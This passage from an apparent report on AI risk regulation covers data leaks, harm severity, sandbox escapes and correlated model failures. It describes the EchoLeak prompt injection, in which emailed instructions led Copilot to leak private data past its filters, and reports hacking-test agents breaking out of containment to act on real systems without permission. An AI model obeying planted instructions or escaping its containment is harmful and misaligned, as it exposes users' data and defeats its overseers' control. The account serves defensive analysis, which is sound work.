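European law has no equivalent of the three ratings. Article 32 of the GDPR requires security "appropriate to the risk" to people's rights and freedoms. An organisation has to consider the likelihood and severity of the risks, the purpose of the data, the state of the art and the cost of the safeguards. The duty applies to the organisation that decides how to use the data and to any supplier that handles the data for it, so it would normally cover both the clinic and the provider of its scribe.

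The article lists measures to take where appropriate, including encryption, replacing names with codes, and regular tests of whether the safeguards work. Systems must have ongoing "confidentiality, integrity, availability and resilience", and the organisation must be able to restore access to personal data in a timely manner after a physical or technical incident.

This duty to restore access to data is closer to a recovery requirement than anything in Article 15 of the AI Act, and it already applies. A clinic that lost a week of notes in a server failure could have broken the law by having no backup. But the law does not define "timely", so a clinic still has to choose its own recovery time. The duty also covers only access to data. It does not extend to restoring confidentiality after a leak, because that would be impossible, so the law has to rely on preventing leaks.

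Article 32 accounts for accidents better than FIPS 199 does. It requires organisations to consider accidental as well as unlawful destruction, loss and alteration of data. That seems to include a scribe overwriting the wrong patient's record. But the article protects only personal data, so it would not cover the marketing company's unreleased plans, however much a leak would cost.

### Memorised text and careless retrieval

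Generative AI adds new ways for data to leak. A language model can memorise parts of its training text, particularly passages that appear many times, and repeat them to someone who has no right to see them. If a provider trained a model on one clinic's notes, the model could reveal a patient's name and diagnosis to another clinic. The provider can't simply delete the patient's data from the model, as it could from a database, so it may have to retrain the model or filter its answers.

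The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Principles for responsible, trustworthy and privacy-protective generative AI technologies* (2023) recommends removing personal information before training where possible and, if revealing the training data would harm people's privacy, testing whether outsiders could extract it. The clinic could avoid the problem with a contract that forbids its provider to train on its data. ABC News' *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026) reports that many AI companies train their models on users' conversations, so without such a contract the clinic may have little protection.

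Many systems also search an organisation's files before answering, and can retrieve a document that the user isn't allowed to see. Suppose a hospital gives its assistant access to every folder. A receptionist who asks why a colleague is away might get an answer drawn from the colleague's medical file. The hospital can prevent this by making the assistant search with the receptionist's permissions, but only if those permissions are correct. In many organisations they are too broad, and nobody noticed before because finding the files took effort.

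### EchoLeak and hidden instructions

An outsider can also plant instructions in a document that an assistant will read. *EchoLeak* (2025) is a case study of a flaw that allowed this in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their emails and files. An attacker could email an employee instructions meant for Copilot. If Copilot later drew on that email to answer a question, it could put private information into its answer in a form that the employee's software sent out automatically, without the employee clicking on anything.

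To guard against this, Microsoft already filtered for hidden instructions, removed suspicious links, and allowed connections only to approved sites. The attack got past all three defences, partly by going through one of Microsoft's own approved services. A risk assessment that multiplied together the chances of beating each defence would have made the system look much safer than it was.

A leak could have been large, because Copilot could reach much of what its users could, but no one is known to have used the flaw in a real attack. Researchers at the security firm Aim Labs devised the attack in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft, which fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, according to a forum post, *Zero-click AI data leak flaw uncovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Customers did not have to install anything, but they also could not protect themselves before the fix, because they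 did not know about the flaw. The official record of the vulnerability, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), appeared on 11 June.

A pharmacy agent would be exposed to the same kind of attack if it read suppliers' messages, had access to patients' records and could send information outside the pharmacy. Its designer could greatly reduce the risk by removing any one of these abilities. For example, a separate program with no access to patient records could read the suppliers' messages and pass on only the product codes and quantities.

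### Software faults and retained chats

Some leaks have little to do with the model. On 20 March 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline after users saw the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI attributed this to a bug in an open-source library that fetched user data from a cache, a fast temporary store. If someone cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the reply could stay in the connection and go to the next user. OpenAI had changed its servers that morning, which made cancellations much more common.

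The bug may also have exposed the payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active during a nine-hour period, including names, email addresses and the last four digits of card numbers, but not full card numbers. OpenAI worked with the library's maintainers to fix the bug, added checks that cached data belonged to the person requesting it, and notified the affected users. Testing GPT-4's answers could not have found the fault, so confidentiality requirements have to cover the whole system.

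Other leaks come from software that works as its makers intended. In *Penny for Your Prompts*, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026) examined the websites of 42 chat platforms, including some for health, law and education. They modified a browser to record which user action caused each data transfer and how the website's scripts captured the content. Twenty-one platforms leaked conversation titles to third-party advertising and analytics trackers, and nine leaked users' exact prompts. Many platforms also sent trackers their users' email addresses, which could link a conversation about symptoms to a named person.

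A platform that keeps conversations can also lose more data in a later failure. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews found that 302.ai, a service that gives customers access to AI tools from many companies, had left 17.6 million files open on the internet. They included more than 144,000 chat logs containing personal information, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026), although nobody has confirmed that a malicious outsider took them. *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the exposed files also included business documents. Retained chats can also reach other people lawfully, including through workplace tools and legal proceedings, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Know Your Secrets* (2026).

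### Sensitivity labels

A sensitivity label is a tag, such as "public" or "confidential", that software can read before it uses a document. Labels are a simple way to match protection to the sensitivity of the data within a single system. For example, a clinic's chatbot could answer freely from the clinic's leaflets but be unable to quote its case files.

The New Zealand Government's *Security and GenAI* describes a government agency that built a public chatbot to help people find services. During testing, the agency discovered that a wrong setting let the chatbot retrieve and share privileged information. Because the agency used sensitivity labels to limit the chatbot's responses, it could fix the problem quickly, before the public had access. The guidance calls this a "scenario" and does not name the agency, so it illustrates how labels can help but is weak evidence of how often they do.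 Testing also helped, since the labels alone had not prevented the fault.

Labels can fail even when an organisation has applied them correctly. Willing (2026) reports in *Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security* that a bug let Microsoft's Copilot Chat summarise emails that customers had marked as confidential. The customers' data loss prevention rules should also have blocked this. The bug, discovered on 21 January 2026, affected emails in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* notes that these folders probably also contained replies from other people.

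For about four weeks, Microsoft Copilot processed emails that customers had labelled to keep it from processing them. Microsoft released a fix in February and said that nobody had seen information they were not already authorised to see. Intelligibberish's *Microsoft Copilot Was Reading 'Confidential' Emails for a Month* (2026) reports this statement but objects that it misses the point of the labels. Both have a case. If Copilot only summarised people's own emails for them, little or nothing leaked. But a hospital that had relied on labels to keep psychiatric letters away from an AI system would have been without that protection and might not have known.

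### Data that nobody labelled

Harmless facts can also become sensitive in combination. Suppose a pharmacy has one file that matches delivery numbers to addresses and another that matches the same numbers to medicines. Neither reveals much alone, but an agent that can read both can work out which houses receive HIV drugs. The high water mark does not account for this either, because two files with low ratings still get a low rating when stored together. Stine and colleagues advise agencies to consider the information in a system as a whole, but a language model can make connections that the person who labelled the files did not foresee.

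Labels also don't cover what users volunteer. An employee of the marketing company might ask its copywriting tool to improve an email telling her manager that she needs time off for chemotherapy. The company rated the tool assuming it would hold product details and advertising plans, but it now also holds unlabelled medical information. Bekos and colleagues note that people routinely describe medical symptoms to chatbots and ask them for legal advice.

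Some protections work without anyone knowing what the data contain. The marketing company can keep trackers off the page, prevent managers from reading employees' chats and delete the chats after a month. These measures would protect the employee's message and the advertising plans equally well. The pharmacy could give its agent access to only one order at a time, so that it never held both complete files at once.

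Limiting how long data is kept can greatly reduce the size of a leak. A clinic that records 20 consultations a day makes 5,000 recordings in a 250-day working year. A thief could take 15,000 recordings at once if the clinic keeps them for three years, but only 100 if it deletes them after five working days. Deletion helps less if nobody notices the thief, who could then copy each day's recordings before the clinic deletes them.

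These limits have drawbacks. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada recommends deleting information once it is no longer needed, but keeping it long enough for people to exercise their right to see it, especially after a decision about them. If a clinic deletes a recording as soon as the doctor signs the note, nobody can later check whether the patient mentioned an aspirin allergy. The pharmacy likewise needs its log of dose changes.

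The clinic and the pharmacy can often keep the evidence they need without keeping all the data. The pharmacy's log needs the order number, the old dose, the new dose and the time, but not the patient's whole conversation with the agent. The clinic could keep recordings for a few weeks, long enough for most patients to read their notes and object, and let only one or two people open them. The marketing company has little reason to keep old chats at all.

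Limits on access are less reliable against hidden instructions. EchoLeak used the employee's own access, so limiting Copilot to what the employee could see would not have stopped it. Limiting it to the files it needed for the current task would have left the attacker much less to take, but it would also have made Copilot less useful, since much of its appeal is that it can search everything. A scribe would lose very little usefulness under the same rule, because it can write today's note without access to any other patient's record.

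## Whether the severity of harm can be known before release

A clinic can find out what data its AI scribe holds by looking through the files, but it has to predict how much harm the scribe could do, which depends on who will rely on the notes, what will go wrong and whether anyone will notice in time. Every way of scaling requirements to potential harm depends on a prediction like this, and people have made wrong predictions about several systems that looked harmless at first.

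### How assessors rate severity

Assessors usually start with the intended use and add any misuse they can reasonably foresee. They then estimate how many people a failure could affect, how vulnerable those people are and whether the harm would be reversible. The European Commission has to consider similar factors before it adds a use to Annex III of the EU AI Act.

Engineers organise this work with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). They list each way a system could fail, with its causes, its effects, the signs that would reveal it and the controls that could limit it. Pan and colleagues adapt the method to AI by looking for failures at four levels. For a pharmacy agent, the list might include:

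- Technical component: the model reads micrograms as milligrams.
- Operating loop: the agent sees no confirmation, so it submits the same order five times.
- Conduct: the agent changes an order that it has no authority to change.
- Network and governance: a second agent approves a wrong dose because it reads only the first agent's summary.

Rating a system's components one at a time can miss serious failures. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure, which the language model presents as current. A technician follows it and does the wrong thing, even though no single component seems to have failed.

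Comparing different kinds of harm requires a common scale. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used a scale with five levels and ten categories of harm, three of which appear below. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, told the experts it surveyed to use the highest level when several harms were possible.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Privacy |
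|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Contained breach of basic data at most |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Breach affecting up to 1,000 people |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Breach affecting up to 1 million people |
| Severe | Up to 1 million casualties | $100 million to $10 billion | Breach affecting more than 1 million people |
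| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Total surveillance or global loss of privacy |

The scale has to cover harm to all of society, so a severe injury to one patient is rated only minor. One death from a false allergy and 40 deaths from a pharmacy agent are both rated substantial. Under FIPS 199, a single death is enough for the highest rating. A rule about "severe" harm therefore means little unless it names the scale it uses.

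The rating also depends on how many people use the system. Suppose a restaurant owner follows a chatbot's advice and keeps $50 a week in tips from each of ten employees. Together, the employees lose $26,000 in a year, which is minor. If 1,000 restaurants do the same, the loss is $26 million, which is substantial. The chatbot's mistake is the same in both cases, and before launch its developer can only guess how many owners will ask about tips and follow the advice.

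### New York City's business chatbot

In October 2023, New York City launched a chatbot to answer business owners' questions about rules, permits and incentives. The New York City Mayor's Office (2023) said the chatbot would save them from scanning "Web page after Web page", and that the city's business service drew on more than 2,000 web pages. The chatbot could not issue permits or fines, so an assessor who considered only its intended use would probably have rated it low-risk.

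Officials knew that a chatbot could give wrong advice. The Markup (2024) reported that Kevin Kim, the city's commissioner for small business services, mentioned the Air Canada case at a panel and said, "That can't happen to government." Kim knew this kind of failure was possible but badly underestimated how likely it was.

Reporters from The Markup and THE CITY tested New York City's AI chatbot in 2024. It told them that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips, that landlords could turn away tenants with federal housing vouchers, and that shops could refuse cash. All three practices were illegal. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) adds that the chatbot could not correctly state the minimum wage.

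The reporters showed that the advice was unlawful, but they did not identify a business that had followed it. If any had, the main victims would have been workers and tenants, who might never have heard of the chatbot. An assessment that considered only the chatbot's users would have left them out.

Mayor Eric Adams admitted that the chatbot's answers were "wrong in some areas" but kept it online, according to Brooklyn Eagle's *NYC’s AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024). The city improved some answers, restricted the questions and added disclaimers. A city spokesperson told Engadget (2024) that the site encouraged users to double-check answers against the linked pages, although the chatbot was meant to save them that work.

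In March 2025 the city widened the chatbot's scope from business to government services generally. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025), published that December, found that the chatbot was still in beta testing and still not consistently accurate. The next mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable", and the city took it down by 4 February 2026, almost two years after the first reports. Mamdani presented the closure as saving about half a million dollars, so the closure is weak evidence that a city will withdraw a system for giving harmful advice.

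### Invented text in Whisper transcripts

In 2022, OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model that anyone could download. Transcription seems like one of the safest uses of AI because the system only has to write down what people say. OpenAI advised against using Whisper in high-risk settings, but it could not see how people used their copies.

For *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke and colleagues (2024) ran thousands of short audio clips through the Whisper model in 2023. About 1% of the transcripts contained phrases or sentences that nobody had said. The researchers judged 38% of these inventions harmful, for example because they added violence or gave someone a false relationship or health condition. Inventions appeared in 1.7% of transcripts for speakers with aphasia, compared with 1.2% for other speakers. Aphasia is a language disorder, often caused by a stroke, that can make it hard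 for people to make themselves understood. Long pauses in speech seemed to trigger the inventions.

An error rate of 1% per clip can mean a high error rate per conversation. If each consultation contained 60 clips and the errors were independent, about 45% of consultations would include at least one invention.

The Associated Press reported in October 2024 that about 30,000 clinicians were using a medical scribe that the company Nabla had built on Whisper, and that it had transcribed an estimated 7 million visits. Nabla deleted the recordings, so clinicians could not check a transcript against the audio. However, Nabla had adapted the model to medical language, so the 1% rate may not apply to its product. Koenecke and colleagues also measured only invented text and did not measure injuries to patients.

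These figures are out of date, because most of the faulty clips no longer produced invented text when the researchers reran them in December 2023. The problem still occurs in medical scribes, though. Fox and colleagues found an invented aspirin allergy in their 2026 audit, but they assessed finished notes from other products, so their error rate cannot show whether transcription itself has improved.

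### The Raine lawsuit and long conversations

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that over several months ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies responsibility. It argued in its November 2025 response that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had told him more than 100 times to seek help. Both accounts are claims made in litigation, not court findings.

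On the day Adam's parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and can weaken in long conversations, because parts of the model's safety training may degrade. Tests that use only single questions can therefore overstate how safe a chatbot is, although OpenAI's statement does not establish what caused Adam's death.

The length of a conversation would matter even if the safeguards never weakened. With a 0.1% chance of failing at each message, they would have a 39% chance of failing at least once in 500 messages. Pan and colleagues cite research on long conversations in which users put pressure on a model. Abrupt shifts in meaning sharply raised the risk of an inconsistent answer, and a statistical model of the time to failure could give a warning before the first one. A developer could test for this before release if it thought to simulate months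 of conversation as well as a single homework question.

Testing before release can also miss situations that are rare among users but involve many people after release. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people a week. A tester who sampled 500 users at random would have only a slightly better than even chance of finding at least one such user.

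OpenAI added parental controls in September 2025. In February 2026 it removed GPT-4o, the model Adam had used, from ChatGPT.

### Agents that left their test environments

Some of the agents that broke into real systems in 2026 had no customers. Developers were testing the agents' hacking skills in environments that were meant to be sealed off from the internet. An assessor who estimated potential harm by counting intended users would have found no one at risk.

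According to Pan and colleagues, agents defeated the containment during testing or used an available connection, and affected real systems. Hugging Face was among the organisations affected. The testers had reduced or disabled the ordinary safeguards, so the agents were in some ways more dangerous than a released product would be. OpenAI and Anthropic have reported such incidents themselves, so the break-ins are well established.

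Pan and colleagues find failures at all four of their levels. An agent found a way out, continued past the intended boundary and acted on other systems without permission, and people supervised the test environment too weakly. They recommend that testers verify each target, allow connections only to approved destinations, plant decoys that reveal an intrusion and automatically isolate any agent that crosses the boundary. The European Commission has responded by asking both companies for information.

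### What 272 experts expected

Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 kinds of AI risk. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, the experts divided 100 points among the five severity levels for each risk they knew about, according to how likely they thought each level of harm was by 2030.

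One of the 24 risks was "lack of capability or robustness", meaning that AI systems fail to perform reliably or effectively under varying conditions. Of the 272 experts, 127 claimed expertise in it. It was not among the five most severe risks, which included dangerous capabilities and cyberattacks. The experts estimated that every risk had at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even if organisations and governments took pragmatic measures. They gave five risks more than a 10% chance, but this was not one of them, so its estimate was between 5% and 10%.

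There are good reasons to doubt such a very high estimate for a catastrophe within five years. The figures are averages of personal judgments, and Saeri and colleagues warn that specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than experienced forecasters do. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, though at least one used a much stricter definition of catastrophe.

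The categories also separate failures that often occur together. The experts rated false or misleading information as its own category and placed it among the five most severe risks. New York's unlawful advice and Whisper's fabricated text would fit there. Overreliance on AI, another category, ranked eighth when experts chose the risks that most concerned them, but twentieth for severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the severity scale may not capture everything the experts worried about.

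The written comments are more useful for setting requirements. One expert expected unreliable systems to cause substantial harm, and thought a catastrophe could happen if critical infrastructure relied on fragile AI components without a fallback. Another thought deployers were mainly responsible for matching a system to a suitable use, but complained that developers don't clearly communicate what their models can do.

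A regulator could use the ratings to decide which risks to study first, but not to decide how strict the rules for a particular scribe should be. As Saeri and colleagues point out, the same technical failure can be negligible in one sector and catastrophic in another.

### Why incident reports cannot give failure rates

Past incidents seem an obvious way to check such forecasts. But a failure rate is

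failure rate = number of failures ÷ number of uses

and collections of incidents generally lack the number of uses. Suppose a database lists 12 false allergies from one AI scribe. If the scribe has written 10,000 notes, the rate is about one in 830. If it has written 10 million, the rate is about one in 830,000.

Incident databases also usually undercount failures. If people report only one false allergy in 50, the 12 reports represent 600 failures. People are more likely to report a death than a mistake that a doctor corrected in seconds, so the average incident in a database is probably more severe than the average failure.

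For New York's chatbot, the counts of errors and users come from different sources and cannot be combined into a meaningful error rate. The city told Engadget that the chatbot had given "thousands of people" accurate answers, but did not say how many had received wrong ones. The reporters who found wrong answers had chosen which questions to ask.

Pan and colleagues use incident stories to classify causes, not to calculate rates. They want registries to publish how many systems are in use and how many hours they run or tool calls they make. Even then, the numbers need careful handling, as the California data on self-driving cars show. Waymo's monthly counts varied more than a simple model of chance predicts, and correcting for this widened the margin of error on its trend by more than 40%.

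Incident reports are still useful for FMEA because they reveal failures that nobody had thought to list. After the Whisper study, for example, anyone assessing an AI scribe should include long silences in the test recordings.

### Reclassification, a common floor and limits on autonomy

If nobody can reliably predict severity, regulators and deployers could classify a system by its actual use and revise the classification as that use changes. New York could have raised its requirements for the chatbot when reporters published the unlawful answers, and again when it widened the chatbot's scope.

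The main weakness of reclassifying a system after release is delay, because people may suffer harm first. City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) reports that New York's agencies have had to declare their algorithmic tools every year for six years. The city also had to create an office by June 2026 to assess those tools and handle complaints. It budgeted $1.4 million for six employees, but in July there was still no sign that the office existed.

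Another option is to set the same minimum standard for all widely used systems, whatever their purpose. The best argument for it is that even a very rare failure can hurt many people if millions use the system. A provider that runs its own service also knows how many users it has. The standard could require tests of long conversations, a way to report failures and a record of how often people use the system.

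The number of people who use a system is a poor guide to how much harm it could do. The New York chatbot had only thousands of users by the city's account, and a pharmacy agent might serve a single shop. Nobody can count all the uses of a downloadable model such as Whisper. A minimum standard that every popular writing tool could meet would be far too low for a hospital.

Requirements could instead depend on how autonomous the system is, as Rabanser and colleagues propose, and on whether people can reverse its actions. A pharmacy can check both before launch by listing every record its agent can change and every message it can send. Pan and colleagues suggest defining an agent's work as carefully as a junior employee's, but restricting its access as if it were an untrusted account.

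This works well for agents but poorly for systems that only produce text. The New York chatbot, Whisper and ChatGPT had little or no power to act in these cases, and any harm depended on what people did with the text they produced. The table shows which systems each approach would probably have held to stricter requirements.

| System | Actual use, with revision | Floor for widely used systems | Autonomy and reversibility |
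|---|---|---|---|
| New York chatbot | Yes, after the first reports | Probably not | No |
| Whisper in hospitals | Yes, if hospitals disclosed it | Yes, if anyone counted the uses | No |
| ChatGPT | Yes, from patterns in conversations | Yes | No |
| Agents in hacking tests | Only after an escape | No | Yes |

Autonomy and reversibility are still the best starting point, because a deployer can assess both without forecasting harm. But the deployer should also ask whether readers can check the system's text and undo any actions they take because of it. A doctor who no longer has the recording can't check a transcript, and a patient may not survive the wrong treatment. An AI medical scribe therefore needs strict requirements even though it never acts alone, while a tool that drafts marketing copy does not if an employee checks each draft against a product sheet.

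The deployer then has to watch for changes in use. For example, employees might start asking the marketing tool whether a food supplement is safe to take with prescription drugs. To detect this, the company could have software sort a random 100 requests a month by topic, without showing managers the messages. If 5% of requests were medical, the sample would almost certainly include at least one medical request. If only one in 1,000 were, the chance would be about 10%, so the company should also block or redirect medical questions from the start.

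## Whether a second model or provider is a real backup

Article 15 of the EU AI Act lets providers make a system robust through redundancy, and a pharmacy that depends on an AI agent might sign up with a second AI company for the same reason. The second model helps only if it works when the first one fails. To cover an outage, it has to stay online while the first is down, and to check answers, it has to get right what the first gets wrong. A model can be good at one of these jobs and poor at the other.

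### How much downtime to expect

A service that is available 99.5% of the time is down for about 44 of the 8,760 hours in a year. At 99.9%, it is down for about 9 hours.

If two services at 99.5% failed independently, both would be down for only 0.005 × 0.005 of the year, or about 13 minutes. If they tend to fail together, the probability that both are down is

P(both) = *p*² + *ρ* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

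where *p* is the probability that each is down and *ρ* is the correlation between their failures. The correlation is 0 if the failures are independent and 1 if the services always fail together. A correlation of only 0.1 would raise the 13 minutes to more than four and a half hours.

Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*, collected the status reports of eight services from OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI up to August 2024. Average availability ranged from 99.59% to 99.94%, counting each minute of partial outage as 30% of a minute of downtime. ChatGPT's 99.66% is equivalent to about 30 hours of downtime a year, and Claude's 99.84% to about 14.

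The median incident took about an hour to resolve, but 6% to 8% lasted more than a day. The pharmacy in the earlier example could manage without its agent for just under nine working hours, so it could get through most incidents, but not all, by processing orders by hand. Incidents also peaked on weekdays and during the working day on the US west coast, so a business there could lose a larger share of its working hours than one would expect from the annual figure.

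These figures are more than two years old and come from the providers themselves. The providers published an explanation afterwards for only about 6% of incidents, so a customer usually can't tell whether two failures had the same cause.

### Backups from the same provider and from another

Another product from the same provider may be a poor backup. When one of Anthropic's three services had an outage, each of the others had one on the same day more than 80% of the time. About 72% of Anthropic's incidents affected all three services, while only 8% of OpenAI's affected all four of its services.

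Chu and colleagues saw no correlation between different providers' failures and suggest using one provider as a backup for another. But in their data, ChatGPT had an outage on 7 of the 29 days when Claude had one (24%), compared with about 11% of all days. If the failures were independent, about three such days would be expected. The difference could be due to chance or to both services failing more often on weekdays. Outages on the same day also need not overlap, so one service may still work while the other is down. A second provider would therefore have helped customers in those years, though the data don't show that the providers failed independently.

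### The outages of 3 September 2026

On 3 September 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all failed within two hours. Outages at a single provider are common, but it is unusual for all three to be down at once, as Walker noted that morning in *Widespread AI outage underway* (2026). The times below come from the companies' status pages, as reported by CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) and eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*.

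| Service | Start (UTC) | End (UTC) | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | About 13:23 | 16:16 | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok | 13:30 | About 17:07 | An outage at its Memphis compute centre |
| ChatGPT and Codex | About 14:43 | About 15:17, with more errors later | A routing error |

All three were failing for at least some users between 14:43 and 15:17. Some people also reported trouble with Google's Gemini, but Google had not acknowledged an incident.

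Claude and Grok may have failed for the same reason. SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, apologised for the Memphis outage to its "impacted compute partners" without naming them. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to use all the capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceXAI data centre in Memphis. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reports that Anthropic had not said whether its problems were related. If Anthropic was using all of Colossus 1, Grok must have been running on other machines, so any common fault would have been in something they shared, such as power or networking.

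ChatGPT's outage is harder to connect to Memphis. OpenAI blamed a routing error. ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on* describes speculation that people who could not use Claude or Grok overloaded ChatGPT by switching to it, but nobody has shown that extra traffic caused the outage. Still, a backup can fail this way even if it shares no equipment with the original, because thousands of other customers have chosen the same backup.

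The next day, Xinhua reported that no public information confirmed a common cause. According to CircleID, Microsoft Azure, Amazon Web Services and Cloudflare had reported no major incidents at the time.

How suspicious the timing looks depends on what counts as an outage. Three independent services that were each completely down 0.5% of the time would all be down together for about four seconds a year. But the averages in Chu and colleagues' data imply that ChatGPT and Claude each had some kind of incident in progress about 3% of the time. If the same was true of Grok, three independent services would all have incidents at once for about 14 minutes a year. On that measure, an overlap of half an hour could easily be a coincidence. The September failures were worse than a typical incident, however, so the expected overlap for failures like these is probably between the two estimates.

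A pharmacy that used Claude with Grok as its backup would have had no reliable service for almost three hours. With OpenAI as the backup, it might have had little trouble. OpenAI's reported errors were in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, and a pharmacy agent would probably connect to OpenAI's models directly. The pharmacy could hardly have predicted this, because customers rarely know which data centres their providers rent. Regulators that supervise AI suppliers are better placed to ask them which data centres they use.

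### Why two models make the same mistakes

Suppose two models each get 1% of a pharmacy's orders wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.01% of orders. With a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives

0.01² + 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.99 ≈ 0.005

so both are wrong on about 0.5% of orders. At 120,000 orders a year, that is about 600 shared errors instead of 12.

Errors can be correlated even if neither model influences the other. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) explains this with a result from software engineering that some inputs are hard for everyone. If 1% of the pharmacy's prescriptions are badly handwritten, and each model misreads 80% of those and 0.2% of the rest, each model has an overall error rate of about 1%. Both models are wrong on 0.64% of prescriptions, 64 times as many as if their errors were independent, and nearly all of those prescriptions are badly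 handwritten.

In the 1980s, some engineers hoped to make software reliable by having separate teams write the same program and comparing the results. Knight and Leveson tested this in 1986 with 27 independently written programs and found that they often failed on the same inputs. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes such shared failures to common readings of ambiguous instructions, common design strategies and similar reasoning. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. Ghanem reports that two such studies in 2026 both found substantial shared failures.

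### Evidence from comparisons of many models

Language models often choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, while random guessing among the wrong options would have produced 33%. The more accurate two models were, the more their errors coincided, even if they came from different companies. If this pattern holds, a second model will catch a smaller share of the first one's mistakes as models improve.

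Many of those models are now old. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 more recent ones from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model based on how often each pair failed together predicted only 2.3%, so comparing models two at a time can make a large group look safer than it is. Because 17 is a small number, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

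No method of choosing among the models' answers can succeed when every answer is wrong. In Chen's tests, this happened much more often when models had to write their own answers. At least one model correctly answered each of the 130 multiple-choice science questions, but when Chen removed the options and asked 79 of the questions again, all the models got the same 10 wrong. Consultation notes and pharmacy orders are closer to the written version, because the model has to write the answer, such as a dose, without a list of options that includes the right one.

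Majority voting across models can be less accurate than using the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a user would not have known which model was right.

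Manrique and colleagues attribute the result to correlated errors. When models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Weak models also lowered the vote's accuracy, since the worst scored under 60%, but their presence can't explain the whole result. The 15 models averaged about 75%, and a majority vote of 15 independent models with that accuracy would be right about 98% of the time.

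Some of the hardest questions depended on a document the models had not received or a court ruling issued after their training. A larger panel would not have answered them, because every model lacked the same information. If a pharmacy's database still shows a patient's old kidney test, a second model that reads the same database will probably approve the same unsafe dose as the first.

### How much diversity helps

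Combining different models helps if they are about equally good. Chen compared a group of models of similar accuracy with repeated answers from the best single model, and the mixed group scored about 2.7 percentage points higher on average. On mathematics problems, the gain was smaller and could have been due to chance. Mixing models of unequal quality was usually less accurate than using the best one alone. Across every trio from a set of 15 models, a majority vote was on average 10 points less accurate than the trio's best member on hard questions and 2 points less accurate on easier ones.

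Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to choose models that fail differently. They collected 38 models' responses to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well each pair's responses compressed together. Text with shared patterns compresses better, so poor compression suggests that two models produce their answers differently. Groups of five models chosen for diversity on this measure gave about 10% fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable groups, a far smaller reduction than independent failures would provide.

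Company names are a poor substitute for such measurements. In Chen's set of 15 models, the average correlation between errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.46 across families on a mix of subjects, and 0.40 and 0.38 on a harder test. In the Colombian study, Claude Opus 4.5 answered more like Gemini 3.1 Pro than like Claude Sonnet 4.5. Kim and colleagues found two models, one from Google and one from a company called Writer, that gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection between the models.

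Ghanem lists what two AI systems can share:

- training data
- an ancestor, such as the same original model
- training methods and vendor
- tools and instructions
- the way they check an answer
- the standard they check it against

Choosing a model from another vendor changes the training methods and perhaps the earlier model it was built from, but both models have probably learned from much of the same public text. If the pharmacy gives both models the same instructions and database, it adds more ways for them to fail together.

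A deployer can measure how much two models' mistakes overlap. The pharmacy could give both models the same 1,000 past orders with known answers. If each model makes ten mistakes, they would probably share none if their errors were independent, and about five if their errors had a correlation of 0.5. This test takes far less work than proving that either model is safe, though the sample should include plenty of difficult orders.

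### Disagreement as a warning

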